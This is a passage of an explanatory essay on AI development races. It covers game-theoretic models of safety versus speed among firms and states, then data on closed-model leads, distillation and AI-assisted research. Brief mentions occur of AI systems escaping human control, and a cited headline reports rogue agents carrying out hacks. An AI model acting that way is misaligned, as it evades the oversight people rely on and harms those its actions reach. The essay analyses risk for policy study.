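| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

The lines cross when about 9,000 rounds are left. The teams may be too cautious before that point and too reckless after it.

If *p*ᵣ stays at 0.6, safety spreads until about 2,900 rounds are left, and then the race enters the dilemma zone. The industry becomes reckless even though its technology is no more dangerous than before. If *p*ᵣ stays at 0.9, this never happens.

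The danger may also grow during the race. If *p*ᵣ rises from 0.4 with 10,000 rounds left to 0.6 with 1,000 left and 0.8 with 100 left, the race begins in the innovation zone, passes through the dilemma zone and ends in the compliance zone. If *p*ᵣ reaches only 0.7 by the end, the race stays in the dilemma zone. If it rises early, from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.85, the race never enters the dilemma zone. The outcome depends on whether the danger rises quickly enough to stay above the line as the finish approaches.

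Even a race that crosses the upper line may not become safe in time. The model's results are averages over a very long run. In a population of unsafe teams, a lone safe team still loses every race, so enough teams have to become safe by chance before safety can spread. Conitzer's tenants, who keep lighting candles because each expects the others to, have the same problem.

Making recklessness less dangerous can also lead to more setbacks. At a *p*ᵣ of 0.8, teams in a short race take precautions and avoid setbacks. If better technology cuts *p*ᵣ to 0.6, they stop taking precautions, and most races end in a setback. But in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, faster safety research makes restraint more likely.

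The right policy depends heavily on how long people expect the race to last. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, wrote that AGI would probably take very long. That would make it a long race, in which the model sometimes supports more risk-taking. But in September 2026 some industry leaders were already speaking of AGI's arrival. In a short race, the model never supports encouraging teams to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and it often supports restraining them.

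### When the setback hits everyone

In the model, a 10% chance of catastrophe would put a short race in the innovation zone, where there is no reason to slow down. This is because the worst outcome it includes is an unsafe team losing what it has earned.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) defends the focus on individual risk by arguing that many of the most severe dangers of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users, whereas climate change threatens everyone together. This is plausible for a faulty product but much less so for a system that escapes human control.

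Han and colleagues tested a shared setback, in which a safe team also loses some or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival fails. This didn't change the two lines for a short race. But the test is weak, since a safe team that has lost the race has hardly any earnings to lose.

A stronger test is to add a catastrophe loss *D* that both teams suffer whoever causes it. Suppose two unsafe teams are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. With *s* at 1.5, the short-race lines become:

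| *D* as a multiple of *B* | Safety is better for the teams above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

If a catastrophe (*D*) is ten times as bad as the prize (*B*) is good, safety spreads once *p*ᵣ passes about 10%. The size of the prize now matters, because a larger *B* makes *D* relatively smaller. If *D* grows faster than *B*, both lines fall, and a race can reach the compliance zone even if *p*ᵣ never changes.

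Adding competitors has the opposite effect on the upper line, which rises from 0.78 to 0.94 when Han and colleagues let five teams race at once. The lower line stays at 0.33. A single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Researchers later extended the model to test ways out of the dilemma zone. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe teams slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. Punishing a rival also slows the safe team. If the safe team is willing to bring both teams to a halt, safe behaviour spreads throughout the dilemma zone.

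Such sanctions can go too far. In the innovation zone, punishment that harms its target a lot and the punisher little makes teams take precautions that reduce their payoffs more than the setbacks would. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It leaves the teams worse off, but the public might still benefit if a setback would have harmed other people.

Safe teams can also reward one another by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds up the recipient and slows the giver. If a team gives up 1.5 steps per round to speed another up by 3, the line above which rewarding teams do better than unsafe ones is at 0.44. Few teams keep giving rewards, because other safe teams accept them and give nothing back. But the rewards help safe teams return after unsafe ones have taken over, and they don't cause over-regulation. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when a technology's danger is unknown,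 and sanctions when it is clearly high.

Regulators may not know which zone they are in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting the two teams choose whether to pledge to be safe. Only a team that breaks its pledge is penalized, either by its partner or by an outside institution. A team that refuses to pledge may take risks, but its rival may then take them too.

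When the danger is low, most teams take risks and refuse to pledge. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful teams make pledges and punish those who break them. When the danger is higher still, teams are safe without a pledge. If penalties are weak, some teams make pledges and break them.

This arrangement works because a team that opts out mainly endangers itself. If such a team could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the right to opt out would be much harder to defend, and the teams that had pledged would gain little protection by racing too.

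Other versions include the public. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models for neglecting users and for focusing on winner-takes-all races, even though several AI systems might share a market. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators do their job only if they have an incentive to. If regulation isn't too expensive, users can provide that incentive by trusting AI only when its regulators are effective.

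Users need information to do this. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who report on developers or regulators. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that bad publicity can push developers towards safety, but not if the reports are unreliable, following the news takes too much effort, or making products safe is too expensive. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly, and whether it behaves safely depends largely on how hard it is for them to check on it. Companies can shift growing risks onto their users unless they have incentives not to.

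Pressure from customers works through sales, so it should be strongest in a long race. A developer that expects to win an enormous prize soon can accept losing some customers in the meantime.

### Unequal competitors

In the original model, every team is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the teams in networks, where each one races and copies only its neighbours. If every team has the same number of neighbours, very little changes. If a few teams have many more neighbours than the rest, unsafe behaviour becomes less common at most levels of danger, and the dilemma zone shrinks but doesn't disappear.

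Hubs are attractive to copy because their earnings from many races add up, and in short races they tend to be safe. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the unequal network almost vanished. So the result depends on teams copying whichever team earns the most in total, even if that team earns little from each race.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced some of the best-connected teams to always be safe. In a short race, this made many of the other teams safe in the dilemma zone but did much less to discourage risk-taking in the innovation zone. In a long race, forcing only the best-connected team to be safe was usually enough to make all 1,000 teams safe, even when they would have earned more by taking risks. This gives some support to regulating the leading developers first. However, forcing a leading team to be safe works only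 if its rivals want to imitate it, and a leading AI company's rivals might overtake it instead.

### One race and a handful of firms

Teams in these models learn by imitation, which takes time and many examples. They see others win or fail, adopt what worked and race again. But a race to AGI might happen only once, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it.

The model's payoffs also assume that a team can go straight on to another race. They are averages per round, so a team that wins the same prize in two-thirds of the time earns 50% more. If there is only one prize, total earnings are a better measure. The short-race lines then move to 0 and 0.67 for any value of *s*, and the innovation zone disappears, because the teams as a group gain nothing by reaching the same prize sooner.

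Han and colleagues note other limits of their model. Repeated discoveries of unsafe behaviour could lengthen the race, public trust in AI could also affect its length, and AGI might require the results of several separate races. The prize in the model is also fixed in advance, so a more capable system is never worth more.

A hundred teams poorly represent a handful of leading developers. With five firms racing in pairs, the upper line rises from 0.78 to about 0.85 under the model's formulas. With two firms, safety is not the more successful strategy at any *p*ᵣ below 1. This is because firms imitate rivals that did better, and on average an unsafe firm always does better than the safe firm it has beaten. Adding a shared catastrophe loss makes no difference, because it cancels out as in Tan's model.

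## How close the rivals are and how many of them there are

The AI race has a few competitors who watch one another closely, and how much a competitor loses by falling behind depends on who they are. Roussel and colleagues credit *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) with the first formal model of rivals skimping on safety in such a race. Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

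Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *E*, where *E* is the enmity between them. When *E* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose the two best teams know that one leads by Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *E*). Overtaking pays if *s* is greater than Δ/*E*, so the leader can be no safer than

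*s* = Δ/*E*

A lead of 0.3 allows a 30% chance of a safe outcome at full enmity and a 60% chance at half that enmity. If two teams are exactly level, both drop every precaution and disaster is certain.

In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. If every team also loses *D* in a disaster, the leader's safety becomes Δ(1 + *D*)/*E*, where Δ is its lead and *E* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 then gives 10% safety when *D* is 0 and complete safety when *D* is 9. So as the loss from catastrophe grows, a developer needs a smaller lead to be careful. Evenly matched teams become no safer, because either can still win outright by cutting safety slightly.

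### What rivals know about each other

The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for capabilities between 0 and 1 and without the extra loss *D*.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
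| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the danger here, though adding teams can sometimes reduce it. Complete ignorance of capabilities is always safest. If capabilities range up to 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

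The highest score always wins in this model, so even a small lead matters enormously. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a better score only improves the odds of winning, and uses "decisiveness" to mean how much it improves them. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Einstein gave an example of the first effect when he later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

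Luck also makes the size of the catastrophe matter to level rivals. Solving this model for two states that know they are level, with *D* added as before, gives

*s* = 2(1 + *D*)/(*mE*)

up to a maximum of 1, where *m* is decisiveness. Take an *m* of 40, at which a lead of 0.1 wins 98% of the time, and full enmity. Safety is then 5% when *D* is 0 and 50% when *D* is 9. So the result that level teams ignore the catastrophe depends on a race without any luck at all.

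### Level pairs and unequal pairs

Roussel and colleagues give two states a simpler choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, but it loses 0.15 of capability against a racing rival.

Four quantities then decide what the states do:

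- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes all
- the cost *C* of uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win
- technological uncertainty σ, which gives the weaker state a better chance

Because *C* is a ratio, it rises only if the catastrophe loss grows faster than the prize.

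The model has four "worlds", named for the stable outcomes in each. In *preemption*, both states race. In *trust*, they play a coordination game, so they may both race or both pause. In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *harmony*, both pause without needing to trust each other. The table gives the values of *C* for each world, calculated from the paper's formulas with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1.

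| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Between | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | Trust | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | Trust | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Subversion | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | Subversion | Above 3.9 |

As the cost *C* rises, evenly matched states become able to keep an agreement to pause before unequal pairs do, but they are the last to pause without one. At a *C* of 2, evenly matched states can both pause if they trust each other, while the laggard in any of the unequal pairs would race anyway. At a *C* of 5, all the unequal pairs pause, but the evenly matched states could still race if they distrust each other.

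This is because a strong leader has little to gain by racing. Once *C* is high enough, the leader pauses no matter what the laggard does. The laggard therefore doesn't have to worry that the leader is secretly racing, and only has to decide whether racing is worth the risk. When the two states are level, each has to worry that the other is racing in secret.

Subversion is less dangerous than preemption, but a treaty would be harder to get. With a gap of 0.2, the racing laggard wins 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6% instead of 15%. The burden of restraint falls only on the leader.

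Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are neck and neck. In their formulas, the range of preemption is widest at a capability gap of about 0.13, where both states race until *C* reaches 3.1. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, so a laggard at that gap can just overtake a leader that pauses, and the leader races to prevent it.

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. With *W* at 0.7, an evenly matched pair enters trust at a *C* of 0.8 and harmony at 5.9. Doubling σ instead puts these thresholds at 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

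Safety and speed are the same quantity in this model, as they are in Armstrong and colleagues', so a racer that takes 15% more risk also gains 0.15 of capability. This assumption matters a lot as the danger grows. Suppose the risk of racing doubles to 30%. If the racer gains no extra speed, a level pair can agree to pause once *C* passes 0.3, and it reaches harmony at 3.1. If the risk doubles because the racer cuts twice as many corners, the pair can agree to pause once *C* passes 0.6, but it reaches harmony only at 21. Greater danger therefore encourages restraint much less if carelessness also gains a racer more capability.

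The model also ends when one state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might later build its own superintelligence, which would weaken the case for pausing if the second system were just as dangerous and the first couldn't stop it.

### When the laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues find that a state may either give up or become desperate when it falls behind. In their model, states gain knowledge of a risky technology at random over time. In one example, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries an 11% chance of disaster, while a version one step below its best carries 1%. A state that catches up can therefore match its earlier performance at much less risk.

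If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. If hostility is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a good chance of winning, the laggard deploys early. Catching up would make it more careful, so in that case a tie is safer than a gap. The leader may also deploy sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

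This differs from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead and a larger lead always improves safety. When Stafford and colleagues add a third state to their model, the safest arrangement at moderate levels of hostility can be two leaders and one laggard.

In the same model, with hostility at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever they can if the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, there is one in which neither state deploys its most powerful version, even if they draw level. A small safety improvement, such as one that cut the risk from 21% to 16%, could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although a large one would not.

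Letting a rival catch up can also end a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, a leader that pauses for its follower sometimes races a little further first. Being level helps there because the firms can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so being level only gives each a reason to undercut the other.

In all the models of states, lower hostility, meaning that a state loses less when its rival wins safely, makes restraint easier whatever the gap between them. Measures that reduce the loss from coming second are therefore more likely to help than attempts to widen or narrow a lead, because the effect of a lead depends on details that governments may not know.

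### Why more firms can mean less safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading the same resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

Once more than a critical number of firms are racing, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm.

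| Firms | Chance of doom | Expected value if the firm is first | Expected value if a rival is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40 | −40 |
| 3 | 30% | 10 | −60 |
| 4 | 40% | −20 | −80 |

With four firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if someone is going to build it, each firm gets a payoff 60 higher from being first. The cost of doom cancels out of that comparison, as it does in Tan's race between two states.

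The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris (2026), they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because a developer can then devote resources to safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk of doom. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

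Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also find that a cautious public project can help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down. More competitors mean more danger in their model, but a public project that puts safety first doesn't behave like another racing firm.

If the harm from a catastrophe grows as AI improves, an industry could pass the critical point without any new entrants. In the invented example, raising that harm from 200 to 250 lowers the winner's expected value in a three-firm race from 10 to −5, if the chance of catastrophe stays the same. In practice, the firms might respond by spending more on safety, which would push the critical point back.

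Gan also finds that more competitors are dangerous, but for a different reason. Each new lab brings its own computing power instead of drawing on a fixed pool. All labs contribute equally to the industry's danger, so each lab's share shrinks as others enter. A lab therefore takes less account of the harm its speed causes, and it has more rivals to win the prize from. In an illustrative scenario, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the model's maximum. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

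### When two rivals are the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. As in *Competitively Irresponsible*, players choose how tightly to restrict their technology, and everyone's safety depends on the player with the loosest restrictions. If that player passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe follows and everyone loses 1. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize worth π to the winner.

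The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest safety rules any player follows. A player with stricter rules can therefore loosen them to that level and gain strength without adding danger, so it does. All players end up with the same rules, which can be no stricter than the player who most wants to win will accept.

Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. That position amounts to a π of zero. But if Compton had been competing against someone with a higher π, his caution would only have made defeat more likely.

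For a case in which the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1/[1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*)/((*N* − 1)απ)]

where *N* is the number of players and α measures how much a stronger technology helps. The next table uses a π of 0.1, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. Against one rival, a technology that is 10% less restricted wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

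| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Even players who fear catastrophe far more than they want the prize will accept a 42% risk if a small advantage makes winning almost certain. Adding players reduces the risk because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat all the others. These are best cases, since there is also an equilibrium in which no player imposes any restrictions.

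One eager player is enough to raise the risk for everyone. If two players each have a π of 0.1 and α is 3, the risk is 6.7%. If one of them has a π of 0.2 instead, both face a risk of 12%.

The finding that two competitors is the most dangerous number holds while π is at most 1, meaning that the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. When π is 2 and α is 3, adding a third competitor raises the risk from 43% to 44%. If the prize grew faster than the catastrophe loss, extra competitors could therefore go from slightly lowering the risk to slightly raising it.

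Polborn and Gan disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how much danger one reckless competitor adds. In Polborn's model, the least cautious player creates all of the risk, so a player who considers being less cautious than the rest faces all of the added danger, however many rivals there are. In Gan's model, each lab creates a fraction of the risk. When Gan keeps the danger from each lab fixed, the incentive to race for the prize peaks at three labs and then weakens, which is closer to Polborn's result. Total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because each new lab is another possible source of disaster.

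Which assumption fits better depends on the kind of catastrophe. If every frontier system might independently escape control, each new developer adds to the danger. If the first system to pass some level of capability would cause the disaster, only the most advanced or least restricted system matters, and many developers could be no more dangerous than two. A merger that leaves two developers instead of five cuts the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 53% in Gan's scenario but raises it from 4.5% to 6.7% in Polborn's example with an α of 3. A merger into a single project would end the competition in both.

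## How fast the value of being first is growing

In most of the models so far, the prize is a fixed number. In practice, the value of being first changes from month to month, and it can move differently from the total value of advanced AI. The total includes everything that customers, followers and the public gain, while the value of being first is only the gap between what the winner and the loser get. If followers catch up within weeks, or can buy the leader's product cheaply, the total can rise sharply while the value of being first shrinks.

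### Estimates of the total

Economists' estimates of the total differ enormously, mostly because they expect AI to take over very different amounts of work. Daron Acemoglu, who is at the cautious end, predicts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and he expects firms to find it profitable for about 23% of those tasks within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4%, the saving across the economy is 0.66%.

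The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani suggested it would raise world output by 7% over ten years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find growth of 30% a year plausible if AI can replace people in nearly all work. Extra output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output, and a shortage of people would no longer limit growth. At that rate the world economy would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. The usual objection is that the tasks AI can't do would limit growth in the rest of the economy.

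The cautious estimates look less secure as AI improves. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. If firms used AI for 40% of all tasks instead of 4.6%, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of about 5.8%. But firms adopt AI more slowly than its abilities grow, and much of the economy's work isn't freelance computer work.

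Company valuations are another guide to the total, though they leave out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Investment is growing quickly too. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

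Valuations can't show how much of a firm's value depends on winning. Two firms are worth $1 trillion each if they will split $2 trillion equally, and also if each has an even chance of taking all of it. The stakes of winning are zero in the first case and $2 trillion in the second.

### How long a lead lasts

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models, which only their developers can run, over open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are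 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the lead in hacking skills alone.

| Lead | When | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open, general ability | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Closed over open, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
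| Closed over open, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Closed over open, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| US over Chinese models | Average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

The December figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Lags at release show no steady trend either. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model.

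A lead measured in index points can change even faster than one measured in days. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 on its Intelligence Index, against 58 for the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, the model was 11 or 12 points behind (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Some of that increase could come from changes in the index, whose tests differ between versions.

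The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the public benchmarks may understate the gap. All of these figures are for released models, so a laboratory with a better unreleased system could be further ahead than they suggest.

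The leading companies have moved closer together. Google's previous model in the tier above its cheaper Flash range scored 30 on the Intelligence Index. Its successor scored 53 in September 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Within three weeks, a new Anthropic model set a record.

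A follower can also take away much of a leader's income without overtaking the leader. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks about five months after Opus came out. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A leader can therefore charge a high price mainly for work that followers' models can't yet do. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks of this kind possible, so followers are always catching up.

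### How followers catch up

In distillation, a follower sends a rival's stronger model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets some of the abilities that the rival developed at great expense, without needing the rival's weights or code.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Many Chinese developers are in roughly that position. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation helps a follower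 as much as having several times more computing power would, though probably not ten times more.

A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answers 71.5% of the questions in GPQA, a difficult science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters gets 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion gets 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. To build a model that can reason across many kinds of task, a follower usually still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

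People disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. Interconnects argues that it contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's strength. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) points out that Moonshot improved on that model even after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences. This suggests that distillation doesn't explain all Chinese progress, though it may still explain a large part.

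Followers also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress in the meantime.

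A commercial lead is harder to protect than a military one. A company can protect its lead by keeping its best model private, but then it can't sell access to it, and if it does sell access, some of its customers may be copying the model. A state could use a secret model without selling it to anyone, though it would still have to prevent theft.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps build better AI could widen a developer's lead. Suppose two developers each advance one step a month, the leader is three months ahead, and each developer's pace doubles once its models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and takes six steps in the three months before the follower gets there. Both then advance two steps a month, so the gap stays at six steps, up from the original three, although the follower is still three months behind.

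A constant lag in time can mean a growing gap in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, so a three-month lag behind the frontier came to mean nearly twice as large a gap in ability.

For the lag itself to lengthen, the leader needs something that the follower won't have three months later. The obvious candidate is more computing power, because a company with more chips can run more AI systems that do research. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

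Google DeepMind gave conflicting accounts of its progress in late 2026. In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. On 29 November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

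Both could be right if AI's work kept progress on trend as further gains became harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models or using a looser definition. AI widens the leader's lead only if it speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals'. If every laboratory gets the same help at the same time, the rivals remain as far behind as before.

### A bigger prize and a smaller first-mover gain

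Suppose AI brings in 10 a month. The leader gets all of it until its rival catches up, and then they share it equally. An eight-month lead puts the leader 80 ahead, so the racing stakes are 80. As in the earlier examples, speeding up alone raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so the first-mover gain *g* is 16. Later, AI brings in 100 a month.

| | Monthly value | Lead | Leader's share minus follower's | Racing stakes | *g* |
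|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 8 months | 100% | 80 | 16 |
| Fast followers | 100 | Half a month | 100% | 50 | 10 |
| Shared benefits | 100 | 3 months | 10% | 30 | 6 |
| Neither | 100 | 3 months | 100% | 300 | 60 |

With fast followers, the total grows tenfold but *g* falls from 16 to 10, because the leader is alone for only two weeks. With shared benefits, the lead lasts three months, but the leader gets 55% of the value in that time and the follower 45%, so *g* falls to 6.

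The last row shows that a shorter lead does not necessarily make the race less tempting. The lead has fallen from eight months to three, yet *g* has almost quadrupled. When the total grows tenfold and the leader still takes everything during its lead, *g* falls only if the lead shrinks to less than a tenth of its former length, which here is about 24 days.

### Could a lead become decisive?

The example assumes that the follower eventually catches up. Advocates of racing to AGI, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *The Free World Must Prevail*, think it might never do so. In their view, AGI would automate most work, and large numbers of AGI systems working together would greatly speed up science and industry. The country that controlled them would gain economic and technological superiority and turn it into military superiority. If AI also sped up AI research, a lead of months could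 become too large to close before a rival could respond.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability will be enough for one country to dominate another. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. They draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and factories take time to build them.

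Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival who falls behind could also steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. Theft is a real possibility because most AI companies reached only the second or third of five security levels in a framework cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Only the highest level protects against a determined effort by a well-resourced state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider these arguments conclusive, because better algorithms might keep producing better algorithms, and AI might make laboratories much harder to hack. The measured leads are also inconclusive. A three-month lead is short at the current pace, but if progress became ten times as fast, it would equal progress that now takes two and a half years.

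Because of these doubts, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for mutual restraint. If both countries race, each gets 1, and a careful country whose rival races gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these numbers, though, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains by racing if its rival doesn't, so racing is still the better choice if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. They warn against relying on the exact figures, but the result depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 2.9, restraint would be the better choice only for a country at least 91% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth 2, anything above 50% would be enough. Their argument also relies on the claim that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

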